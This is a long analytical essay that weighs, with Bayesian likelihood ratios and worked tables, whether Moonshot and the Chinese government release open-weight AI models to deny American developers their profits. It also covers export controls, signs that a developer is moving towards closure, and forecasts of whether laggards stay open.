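Moonshot also published more than hosts needed. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the weights came with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure (MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv). That fits a developer seeking scientific credit or recruits, but it is weak evidence. Many Chinese developers publish detailed technical reports with their models, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so Moonshot may have been following the custom.

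Whether the release paid for itself depends mostly on how many sales Moonshot gave up. It had some to lose, since its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million in April, according to Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026). But it ran out of computing capacity within three days of launching K3, so it couldn't have served many of the customers who went to other hosts. The release may well have paid for itself without any harm to rivals.

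Kotasthane and colleagues don't accept that a shortage of computers is the main reason for Chinese open releases. They point out that Chinese cloud companies have had idle capacity for running models, and that Alibaba has published the most even though it has more computers than any other Chinese developer. Alibaba's record shows that a developer can have other reasons to publish, but not that Moonshot would have published K3 if it could have served everyone itself. Idle machines elsewhere help only if Moonshot can rent them and they run K3 well. Still, this ratio is the least certain of the five.

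The release history favours rent denial as the motive. Moonshot kept publishing its flagship models as it caught up, and K3 was better than any earlier open model. A company protecting the income it earns from selling access would probably have kept K3 closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.7-Max.

The percentages in the table are invented. They show how likely each fact would be if rent denial had been decisive, and how likely it would be if it hadn't.

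| Evidence | If decisive | If not | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's 2024 remark | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Terms for large hosts | 15% | 45% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Technical report and training tools | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Too few computers to serve customers | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Full weights of the best open model yet | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.375 |

Multiplying prior odds of 0.25 by 0.375 gives about 0.09, so the probability that rent denial was decisive falls from 20% to about 9%.

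The next table shows the result for other priors and other values of the shortage ratio. A ratio of 1 means the shortage is not evidence for or against the motive.

| Prior probability | Shortage ratio 1 | Shortage ratio 0.5 | Shortage ratio 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| 75% | 69% | 53% | 36% |

Changing the prior makes more difference than changing the weakest ratio. Someone who starts at 50% or below always ends up thinking that rent denial probably wasn't decisive, while someone who starts at 75% can still think that it was. The public evidence on K3 isn't strong enough to make them agree. An internal message about hurting rivals would have far more effect, raising the 9% to about 65% with the ratio of 20 used earlier.

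### Counting the same cause twice

Multiplying ratios is legitimate only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose an observer who has already counted the licence terms learns that Moonshot told investors it needed more revenue. A developer set on rent denial would be less likely to say this, but multiplying by another third could count the same evidence twice, since Moonshot may have written the licence clause because it needed revenue.

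Suppose that 20% of developers practising rent denial need revenue badly, compared with 60% of others, and that only developers in need do either of these things. Of those in need, 75% charge hosts and 80% tell investors they need money. Then:

| Evidence | If rent denial is decisive | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges hosts | 15% | 45% | 1/3 |
| Tells investors | 16% | 48% | 1/3 |
| Does both | 12% | 36% | 1/3 |

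The two facts together provide exactly as much evidence as either one alone. An observer who counted them separately would multiply one-third by one-third and get one-ninth, instead of using one-third once. Starting from 50%, that observer would put the probability of rent denial for K3 at 11% instead of 27%. In real cases the overlap is rarely complete, because a statement can add a little evidence if the clause left some doubt about the company's need for money.

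People who believe in rent denial can make the same error. K3 was close to the frontier, it was popular, OpenAI cut its prices, and Anthropic abandoned a plan to raise the price of its Sonnet 5 model, according to Liu. Someone who gave each of these facts a likelihood ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 16 and move from 20% to 80%. But the popularity and any effect on prices follow from the model's quality, so they add almost no evidence once the quality is counted.

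The five ratios for K3 have a milder version of this problem. A developer short of computers relies on hosts, which gives it a reason to charge them, so the shortage and the licence terms overlap. Setting the shortage ratio to 1 removes the overlap but probably overcorrects. With a prior of 20%, the probability that rent denial was the decisive motive for releasing K3 is therefore somewhere between 9% and 16%. It probably wasn't, though people at Moonshot may well have enjoyed the trouble the release caused OpenAI and Anthropic.

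### The charge against the Chinese government

The Chinese government's motive has to be judged separately from Moonshot's. Officials could support open models to reduce American companies' profits even if every developer had ordinary business reasons to publish its models. A government also has more to gain from reducing those profits than a start-up does.

Burns makes the charge most directly in his Irregular Warfare Initiative essay. He argues that government subsidies free Chinese developers from having to earn back what they invest, and that China hopes to slow American developers until it can leapfrog them. He compares the effect to dumping, but says it is permanent. The technology chief of Palantir, an American software company, also called Chinese open models an economic threat, according to Semafor's *US grapples with rise of Chinese open-source AI* (2026). That claim is about the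 models' effect and could be true whatever Chinese officials intended.

In trade law, dumping usually means selling a product abroad for less than at home. K3's weights are free in both places, so the prices don't differ. Trade authorities can sometimes compare the export price with the cost of production instead, but then they would have to choose between the cost of another copy, which is almost nothing, and the cost of training. RedMonk is right that "dumping" fits badly. A government could still subsidise free models to hurt foreign companies without meeting the legal definition.

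American officials have mostly accused China of things other than trying to deny rivals their profits. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reduces the case for banning Chinese models to two claims, that their developers stole American technology through distillation and that the models threaten national security. If the theft claim is true of K3, it helps explain how Moonshot could afford to make the model, but not why Moonshot gave it away.

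The two House committee chairs come closer in the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report. They write that leading Chinese developers are losing heavily, with state help, while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. They compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and similar equipment from ZTE. But they accuse China of trying to make American companies dependent on its models, as in the title of the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

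Creating dependence and denying rents require different behaviour later on. A government that wants customers to become dependent should expect its companies to raise prices or tighten terms once those customers find it hard to leave, which lets OpenAI and Anthropic charge more as well. If the government instead wants to drain American profits, it should try to keep the free alternative as cheap as possible for as long as possible. The House chairs say the "monetization phase has begun" and cite licences that make large commercial users negotiate. If they are right, that supports the claim that the goal is dependence and weakens the claim that it is rent denial.

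### What Chinese planners and scholars have written

The opposing view is that, even if American companies lost nothing, the government would still want Chinese companies to use AI, other countries to adopt Chinese technology, and Chinese developers to cope with American chip controls.

Chinese officials supported openness before anyone was earning large profits from language models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's AI plan of 2017. Officials could since have adopted rent denial as a motive, but they didn't need it to support openness in the first place.

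Later documents are mostly about adoption. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey, finds that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 focuses on building up domestic computing power and other resources and bringing AI into more of the economy. The House chairs say the State Council, China's cabinet, has also called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the council's 2025 plan for spreading AI, which includes a promise to help developing countries build their AI capabilities.

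In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage openness and sharing. At the conference, 29 countries founded a new AI cooperation organisation based in the city. Xi also called for models to be secure and controllable, and Webster reads the speech as an attempt to have both openness and control. Xi was addressing possible partners and wouldn't have announced a plan to hurt American companies, so the speech is little evidence of whether one exists. The same is true of the Chinese government's response to American threats of sanctions. DW reports that the government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", but it would have done so whether or not the accusations and threats were fair.

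Texts written for Chinese readers are more revealing. According to the House chairs, researchers at a state academy described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that receive open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang and a co-author also note, with some satisfaction, that American regulators would find it hard to stop published weights from spreading. None of this would reassure foreign customers, so these writers were evidently willing to publish unflattering aims. Yet in these passages none of them names American companies' profits as a target. The passages also aren't government orders, and professors sometimes describe a policy as more coherent than it is.

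Chinese officials have considered restricting the models, which is the strongest evidence against the rent-denial charge. In July, the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, one question was whether foreigners should still be able to download the weights freely. A government that wanted to deny American companies their profits would be reluctant to cut off foreign access, although it might do so if it feared that the models could help hackers attack China.

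Some rough figures show how much this evidence could matter. Suppose that if the government's main aim were rent denial, a planner or scholar would have a 40% chance of saying so in passages like these. The lack of such a statement then has a ratio of 0.6. Suppose also that a government with that aim would have a 20% chance of discussing limits on foreign downloads, compared with 50% for a government with other aims. Such a discussion then has a ratio of 0.4. An observer who began at 50% would end at about 19%, and one who began at 75% would end at about 42%. These estimates are less secure than those for K3, because outsiders see very little of what Chinese officials tell each other.

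### Where the state's money goes

Public money helps Chinese developers. The House chairs list state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The state-owned phone company China Mobile took part in Moonshot's $2 billion funding round in spring 2026, according to Trend Hunter, though a fund belonging to the delivery company Meituan led it. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cost of renting computers to train models.

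These subsidies make a model cheaper to train whether or not the developer publishes it, so they show that officials want Chinese companies to build AI, but not that officials want the models given away. The sums also suggest other priorities. The national AI fund that RedMonk mentions has $8 billion, while the latest round of China's chip investment fund raised $47.5 billion, almost six times as much. A chip fund addresses China's dependence on foreign hardware and doesn't directly affect OpenAI's margins.

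*Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* reports that regional governments have been funding open-weight models and online communities where local companies can share models and data. It also reports that the central government wants AI to spread through the economy even if technology companies earn less profit. Chinese officials may therefore accept low profits for their own developers, which makes low profits for American developers look more like a side effect than a goal.

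Local governments also compete with one another. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) finds that more than thirty provincial governments are backing competing AI companies. In its development plan, Anhui province gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing. If officials in Anhui pay a local developer to outdo one in a neighbouring province, the resulting model may reduce Anthropic's income even if nobody in Anhui considered Anthropic.

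### Chip controls

American export controls give Chinese officials another reason to support open models. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. They also report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A country in that position benefits when foreign companies run its models on their own machines and foreign programmers improve them.

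Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. A company such as Huawei can adapt its chips and software to a model it can download and inspect, and each popular open model that runs well on Huawei's chips reduces developers' dependence on Nvidia's software. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, so Huawei needs the experience. Chinese ministries, banks and the army can also run an open model offline on secret data, without a supplier who could switch it off.

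Observers disagree about how much of the policy is a response to US chip export controls. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, the US chip export restrictions in October and the launch of ChatGPT in November. Cheung and Wang call support for open weights a deliberate response to constraints. USCC sees a coherent strategy that would make sense even without the controls, because factories and robots using open models produce data that can improve later models. The 2017 phrase somewhat supports USCC's view, since it came five years before the 2022 controls.

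Both accounts pass the test of the imaginary grant. A government with these aims would have no reason to change its policy if somebody reimbursed OpenAI and Anthropic for every dollar they lost to Chinese models. Huawei would still have models to adapt its chips to, Chinese factories would still have cheap AI, and other countries would still be using Chinese technology.

### One government, several licences

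If the Chinese government were using open models to drain American profits, Chinese companies would probably behave more alike. In August 2026, DeepSeek was using the MIT licence, Moonshot was asking large hosts for a share of revenue, and ByteDance was keeping its Doubao models closed. In November, Alibaba closed its flagship model again.

The significance of these differences depends on how the government is supposed to have acted. If it had ordered its leading developers to publish, nearly all of them should have done so. If each of five developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance) had a 95% chance of obeying, the probability that two or more would keep their flagships closed is about 2%. If each made its own choice and had a 60% chance of publishing, that probability is about 66%. The likelihood ratio is roughly 0.03, which is strong evidence against an order even if these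 figures are somewhat inaccurate.

The government could instead have funded developers only if they published their models. In that case, a fund's terms should include that condition, or a company that closed its models should have lost support. Alibaba is a good test because RedMonk lists it among the companies that receive state help. A plan to drain American profits would also need to compensate developers for the sales they gave up, so Moonshot would have less need to collect money from hosts.

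The last possibility, that the government merely permits the releases, is almost certainly true, since, as Webster notes, it could have stopped any of them. But it could have permitted them from any motive. Rent denial was decisive only if officials would have blocked K3 had American companies lost nothing by it. None of the evidence suggests that they would have, and the discussions at the Ministry of Commerce suggest that their main doubts are about security and control.

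The developers' own accounts also make it less necessary to assume a central plan. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the company's flagship was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous DeepSeek became by publishing its R1 model. Li added that Americans wouldn't accept a paid service run by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the government was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think officials saw the admiration it won abroad and decided to support a trend that had already begun.

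Rent denial is therefore unlikely to be the Chinese government's main reason for supporting open models, though some officials probably welcome the pressure on American companies. Webster also allows for this, as retaliation against the United States for trying to hold China back with chip controls.

### Common mistakes

In arguments about both Moonshot and China, people often infer intent from effect. An essay by bturtel compares free models with the subsidised goods that undercut American factories, and says the models make life harder for American developers "whether intentional or not". The author concedes that the free models may be a response to chip controls, or have no plan behind them, but ends by asking why China wouldn't repeat something that had worked before. The comparison with factories gives a reason to suspect a plan, so it belongs in the prior, but the harm to American developers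 shouldn't raise the estimate any further.

It is also a mistake to assume that everyone in a company or country has the same aim. Burns writes that "China" chose a strategy of removing American profits, but Lin counts 5,100 Chinese AI companies, many of them in ruinous competition with each other. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. They were competing for Chinese customers. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute within Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers wanted income from access. Anyone who says that Alibaba wanted to hurt OpenAI should be able to say who at Alibaba wanted this and whether that person's view prevailed.

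The hardest mistake to notice is choosing an explanation that no evidence could count against. If a Chinese developer releases a model for free, one can say it is getting Americans addicted. If it starts to charge, one can say the addiction has worked, and if it closes the next model, that users are now locked in. Each of these actions has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the theory is compatible with all of them. To make the theory testable, the House chairs could predict that Chinese companies will raise prices for foreign customers who can't easily leave, and by more than for customers at home. Alibaba priced the closed Qwen4-Max a quarter below its predecessor, which would then count somewhat against the theory.

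More innocent explanations can have the same fault. Kotasthane and colleagues give five reasons for Chinese openness, and it is easy to find one that fits any release. A shortage of chips is a better explanation for K3 because later evidence could disprove it. If Moonshot gets enough chips and still publishes its next flagship immediately, without charging hosts a fee, the probability of rent denial should go up.

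## Forecasting whether a laggard will stay open near the frontier

Knowing why Moonshot published K3 helps predict whether it will publish its next flagship. That forecast matters to leading developers, investors and governments, who make plans that depend on whether good free models keep appearing.

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on training its next model. In the first section's example, the model would earn $2.5 billion above running costs if there were no close free substitute and $0.6 billion if there were one. If the leader thinks a substitute has a 50% chance of appearing, it expects a profit of $550 million after training. At 90% it expects a loss of $210 million, and it breaks even at about 79%. A leader that expects open releases can therefore decide against a training run before any laggard has published anything. The same expectation could also make a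 leader more ambitious, because it can charge only for its model's advantage over the free one and would earn nothing from a model that was no better.

Investors face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for valuations of nearly $1 trillion. RedMonk points out that to justify them, the companies must keep growing at profitable prices while cheaper models compete for their customers. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) expects the frontier developers to be fine anyway. Unless investors agree with him, they need to forecast whether Moonshot will stay open.

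*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Other countries worry about losing access to Chinese open models. In The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says that start-ups and research institutions around the world have turned to these models and would suffer badly if the supply stopped.

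### A rule for the decision

A developer publishes its weights if:

benefits of openness + (value it puts on $1 of the leader's losses × the leader's losses) > profit on the sales it gives up

The earlier ledger covered the benefits and the forgone sales. A developer that doesn't care about its rivals values their losses at zero.

All three quantities change as the capability gap shrinks. Forgone sales grow fastest, because many more customers will pay for a model that matches the best than for one that is far behind. The leader's losses also grow. The benefits of openness could rise or fall, since a stronger model attracts more attention but gains less from outsiders' improvements.

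Qiu and colleagues add the cost of documenting a model and making it safe to publish, which rises with the model's capability. Suppose that the reputation from a fully open model is worth 80% of the revenue it generates, that a closed developer keeps 50% of revenue, and that running the model costs 10%. With these invented figures, a weak model with a performance of 0.3 is worth 0.30 to its developer if open and 0.12 if closed. At a performance of 1, it is worth 0.16 if open and 0.40 if closed. So even a developer that gains a lot of reputation from openness has reason to stop once its models are good enough.

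The next table applies the rule to one laggard at three distances from the leader. It assumes that no other free model comes close, that every dollar the laggard earns from a closed model comes out of the leader's profit, and that two closed developers would avoid a price war. The leader's profit is before training costs, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap | Parity |
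|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of openness | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Profit on sales given up | 20 | 200 | 600 |
| Leader's profit if the laggard stays closed | 2,480 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| Leader's profit if the laggard publishes | 2,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Leader's losses from publication | 480 | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| **Laggard's net gain if it ignores the leader's losses** | **+40** | **−120** | **−500** |
| **Net gain if it values them at 10 cents per dollar** | **+88** | **+50** | **−310** |
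| **Net gain if it values them at 30 cents per dollar** | **+184** | **+390** | **+70** |

When the laggard is far behind, it publishes whether or not it wants to hurt the leader, so its decision isn't evidence for or against rent denial. When the gap is narrow, it publishes only if each dollar the leader loses is worth more than about 7 cents to it. At parity, that threshold is about 26 cents.

### Why a rent denier might stay open after catching up

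A developer practising rent denial will not necessarily close its models once it catches up. In the table, the developer that values each dollar of the leader's losses at 10 cents closes at parity because publishing would now cost it $600 million of its own profit. Its benefit from hurting the leader still rises, from $170 million at the narrow gap to $190 million at parity, where publication would cost the leader $1.9 billion, more than at any other distance.

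Suppose instead that the laggard catches up but has so few computers, or so few foreign customers willing to trust it, that a closed model would earn it only $60 million. The benefits of openness now exceed the lost sales, so it publishes even if it ignores its rivals. If it wants to hurt them, it has more reason to publish than ever, as does a government that sells no models and wants American companies to earn less.

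Rent denial therefore predicts closing only if the developer expects to earn the rents itself. If it could take half the leader's market with a closed model, publishing would destroy $1.25 billion of its own profit and $1.25 billion of the leader's. Openness would bring it $100 million in benefits, so publishing would be worthwhile only if it valued each dollar the leader lost at no less than 92 cents of its own profit.

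Whether a laggard stays open also depends partly on what other laggards do. If several catch up at about the same time and one publishes its model, the rest have much less to protect by staying closed, as Alibaba found when it opened Qwen3.8-Max after K3.

### What the other motives predict near the frontier

A developer that publishes because it is short of computing power should stay open even after it catches up with the leaders, for as long as the shortage lasts. As it gains capacity, it could become less open gradually, starting by waiting longer before releasing the weights, since the first weeks of sales are the most valuable.

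DeepSeek may soon test this. It reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If DeepSeek stayed open because it lacked computers, the money makes it more likely to stop releasing its models openly, provided it can buy chips. If it stayed open because openness is part of its culture, as Liang Wenfeng says, the money should make little difference.

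Chipmakers and cloud companies have different incentives once their models reach the frontier. Nvidia can sell chips to whichever host runs an open model. Alibaba's cloud business earns money only from its own customers, and an exclusive model gives them a better reason to choose Alibaba than one every host offers. A cloud company should therefore tend to close its best model when it catches up, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. A chipmaker should stay open, although Nvidia may prefer to stop short of the frontier to avoid competing with its largest customers.

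Once a company that uses openness to recruit catches up with the frontier, it has even less need to release its flagship model openly, because the chance to work on one of the world's best models attracts researchers anyway. We should expect it to keep the flagship closed but continue publishing papers.

A founder who believes in openness will probably keep releasing models openly after catching up with the frontier, even at a large cost, unless a model seems too dangerous or the company is running out of money. The forecast then depends on who controls the company. New investors or managers may not share the founder's belief, and they will be most tempted to overrule the founder when the model is worth most.

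Legal exemptions give a developer little reason to publish its models near the frontier, because the European exemption no longer applies there and the White House could extend its testing framework to open models. A developer that publishes to avoid testing will probably change its policy when the rule changes, however far behind the frontier it is.

### Signs to watch

A developer can become less open without announcing it. RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open "in some fashion", a description that covers very different terms. These signs show whether a developer is moving towards closure:

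| Sign | Why it matters | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter licence | The developer sees customers worth charging | Moonshot added terms for large hosts with K3 |
| Longer wait for the weights | Exclusive sales have become more valuable | Moonshot took 11 days with K3 and about 13 with K3.1 Pro |
| Only small or reduced models | The flagship has become the product | Alibaba left image input out of the open Qwen3.8-Max |
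| New paid products | The developer may have more sales to protect | Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max in its QwenWork and Qoder apps |
| More computing power | The developer can serve customers itself | Meta's new data centres |
| Stock-market listing | Shareholders will want revenue | Moonshot has filed in Hong Kong |
| Safety rules | Publishing a capable model becomes costlier or slower | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for testing by security partners |
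| Export controls | A government can overrule the developer | China's draft rules of October 2026 |

The waiting time is the easiest sign to measure. RedMonk thinks delays are getting longer overall and suggests watching whether the usual 10 to 14 days for Chinese models increases. There was no warning sign by that measure with K3.1 Pro.

A stock market listing is weak evidence that a developer will close its models. Z.ai went public in January 2026 and still published GLM-5.3 in August. New paid products are also ambiguous. A coding assistant can give a developer a reason to close the underlying model, or it can bring in revenue while the model stays free. Several signs together would be more persuasive, unless they all follow from one event, such as a new funding round.

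### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would let the government restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

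AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal does not cover paid interfaces, websites and apps, so customers abroad could still use the models through them. The controls would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese developer with a very large model could therefore sell access to foreigners freely but might need permission to publish the weights. This would make it harder to release the models for which openness already gives up the most sales. A developer could avoid the size limit by publishing a model just below 2 trillion parameters, though the capability test might still catch it.

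Like the ministry's discussions in July, the draft is evidence against rent denial being the Chinese government's main aim, because it requires extra paperwork for weights but not for paid access. The draft protects Chinese companies' sales and gives officials more control over those companies' best technology.

The draft does not amount to a ban. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said in late October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights while the public consultation was still open. The draft is also milder than it might have been. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, officials had considered options in July as severe as barring public release. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that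 the industry pushed back, warning that tighter controls would limit foreign adoption. Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times that the government isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the next day Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The draft may have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep the model closed, but its wish to sell access would explain that decision just as well. It would be clearer evidence if a developer applied for permission to publish and didn't get it.

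### What public forecasts say

Most public forecasts predict how good open models will be, not whether a particular developer will publish its best model.

In mid-2026, before K3 appeared, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model would lead a major overall benchmark ranking for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. It gave a 35–45% chance that an open model would reach first place. Together, these forecasts imply that an open model that reached first place would have about a one-in-three chance of leading for the required 91 days. The median lead lasts about seven weeks, and open models had been about four months behind closed ones. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

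K3 has since narrowed the gap, which should raise the estimate, while Alibaba's return to closed flagships should lower it. An open model could miss first place because nobody can build one that good or because the developer who does keeps it closed, and the forecast can't separate these two causes.

These forecasts about Chinese models have a similar problem, because none predicts whether anyone will publish the weights. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Claude Fable by March 2027, but a closed model would count. In April 2026, its forecasters expected an open model to match Anthropic's Mythos by 15 December 2026 on average, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. Also in April, traders on a market listed in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* gave DeepSeek a 21% chance of having the top-ranked model before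 2027.

Two questions on the prediction market Manifold come closer. Around March 2026, traders gave a 70% chance that OpenAI would release another open model before the end of the year, although a small one would presumably count. They gave only a 15% chance that a major developer would return to publishing frontier models to win over the American administration. That prediction comes from an annual industry report. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* says it counts as correct only if the model is at or near the frontier and the developer explicitly appeals to American competitiveness or policy. Meta nearly met those conditions in the autumn with Muse Spark Open, which it advertised as the most capable American open-weight model, so 15% now looks too low.

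Ambiguous wording can ruin even a popular forecasting question. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered several years in turn. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

A more useful question would specify the developer, the model and the terms. For example, will Moonshot publish the full weights of its next flagship within 30 days of launch, under a licence no more restrictive than K3's? A simple starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Moonshot published the weights of K2, K3 and K3.1 Pro, so the rule gives a 4/5, or 80%, chance that it will publish the next flagship's weights, ignoring the deadline and licence. Alibaba published one of the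 last four Max flagships in the earlier table, which gives 2/6, or 33%. If Moonshot's releases all reflect a single decision, they count as one success and its figure falls to 67%. These estimates leave out the export controls and Moonshot's listing, which should both lower Moonshot's figure somewhat.

### Promises about the next model

Because nobody can recall published weights, a business can keep running a version it has already downloaded, but the developer can still break a promise to publish the next model.

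Such promises are hard to keep because a developer makes them before it knows how good the model will be. A promise attracts builders and good publicity straight away. If the model turns out to be mediocre, the developer loses little by publishing it, but if the model is excellent, publishing it means giving up large sales. We should therefore trust the promise least when the model is excellent, which is also when people would most want it published.

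Under the decision rule, a laggard will keep a promise to stay open only if breaking it would cost more than publishing. In the earlier example, a laggard that ignores its rivals would lose $120 million by publishing at the narrow gap and $500 million at parity, so breaking the promise would have to cost more than those amounts. A wish to hurt the leader makes the promise more credible. A laggard that values each dollar of the leader's losses at 10 cents would publish at the narrow gap even if breaking the promise cost nothing, and at parity breaking it would have to cost more than $310 million.

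Part of the penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation. Builders who remember that Meta never published Behemoth's weights have reason to discount its later promises, even though it eventually released Muse Spark Open. A promise with a named model, a date and a licence is easier to check, so breaking it is more embarrassing.

A contract could make it even harder for a developer to back out of releasing its weights. The developer could promise large customers refunds if the weights didn't appear on time. It could also leave the weights with an independent escrow agent to publish on a set date. Software buyers already use escrow to protect themselves against suppliers that go bankrupt. The risk is that the agent would publish a model that testing has just shown to be dangerous. An exception for dangerous models is sensible, but if the developer decides when it applies, it can use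 the exception to protect its sales. An outside body with access to the test results and no stake in the revenue would have to decide.

A licence like Linux's GPL wouldn't bind a developer that owns everything in its model. It might bind one that builds on another company's model released under such a licence, but RedMonk points out that the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights, and without copyright the licence may have no force.

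Governments can strengthen a developer's promise to stay open by attaching conditions to funding. For example, a training grant could require the developer to publish the model or repay the money. General support for AI is less reliable. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a subsidy for using AI can lead a developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open, because the extra demand makes charging more attractive. Governments can also prevent a developer from keeping its promise. Moonshot may sincerely intend to publish its next flagship, but under China's draft rules it might need a licence to do so.

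A developer practising rent denial benefits if investors believe its promise of a free substitute, because they may then refuse to fund the leader's next model, even before the laggard has published anything. In the example at the start of this section, raising the expected chance of a substitute from 50% to 90% turned a $550 million profit into a $210 million loss. An escrow arrangement wouldn't prove rent denial, because a developer that wants others to build on its model also benefits from binding itself. An announcement aimed at the leader's investors, for instance one made just before the leader sold shares, would be better evidence.
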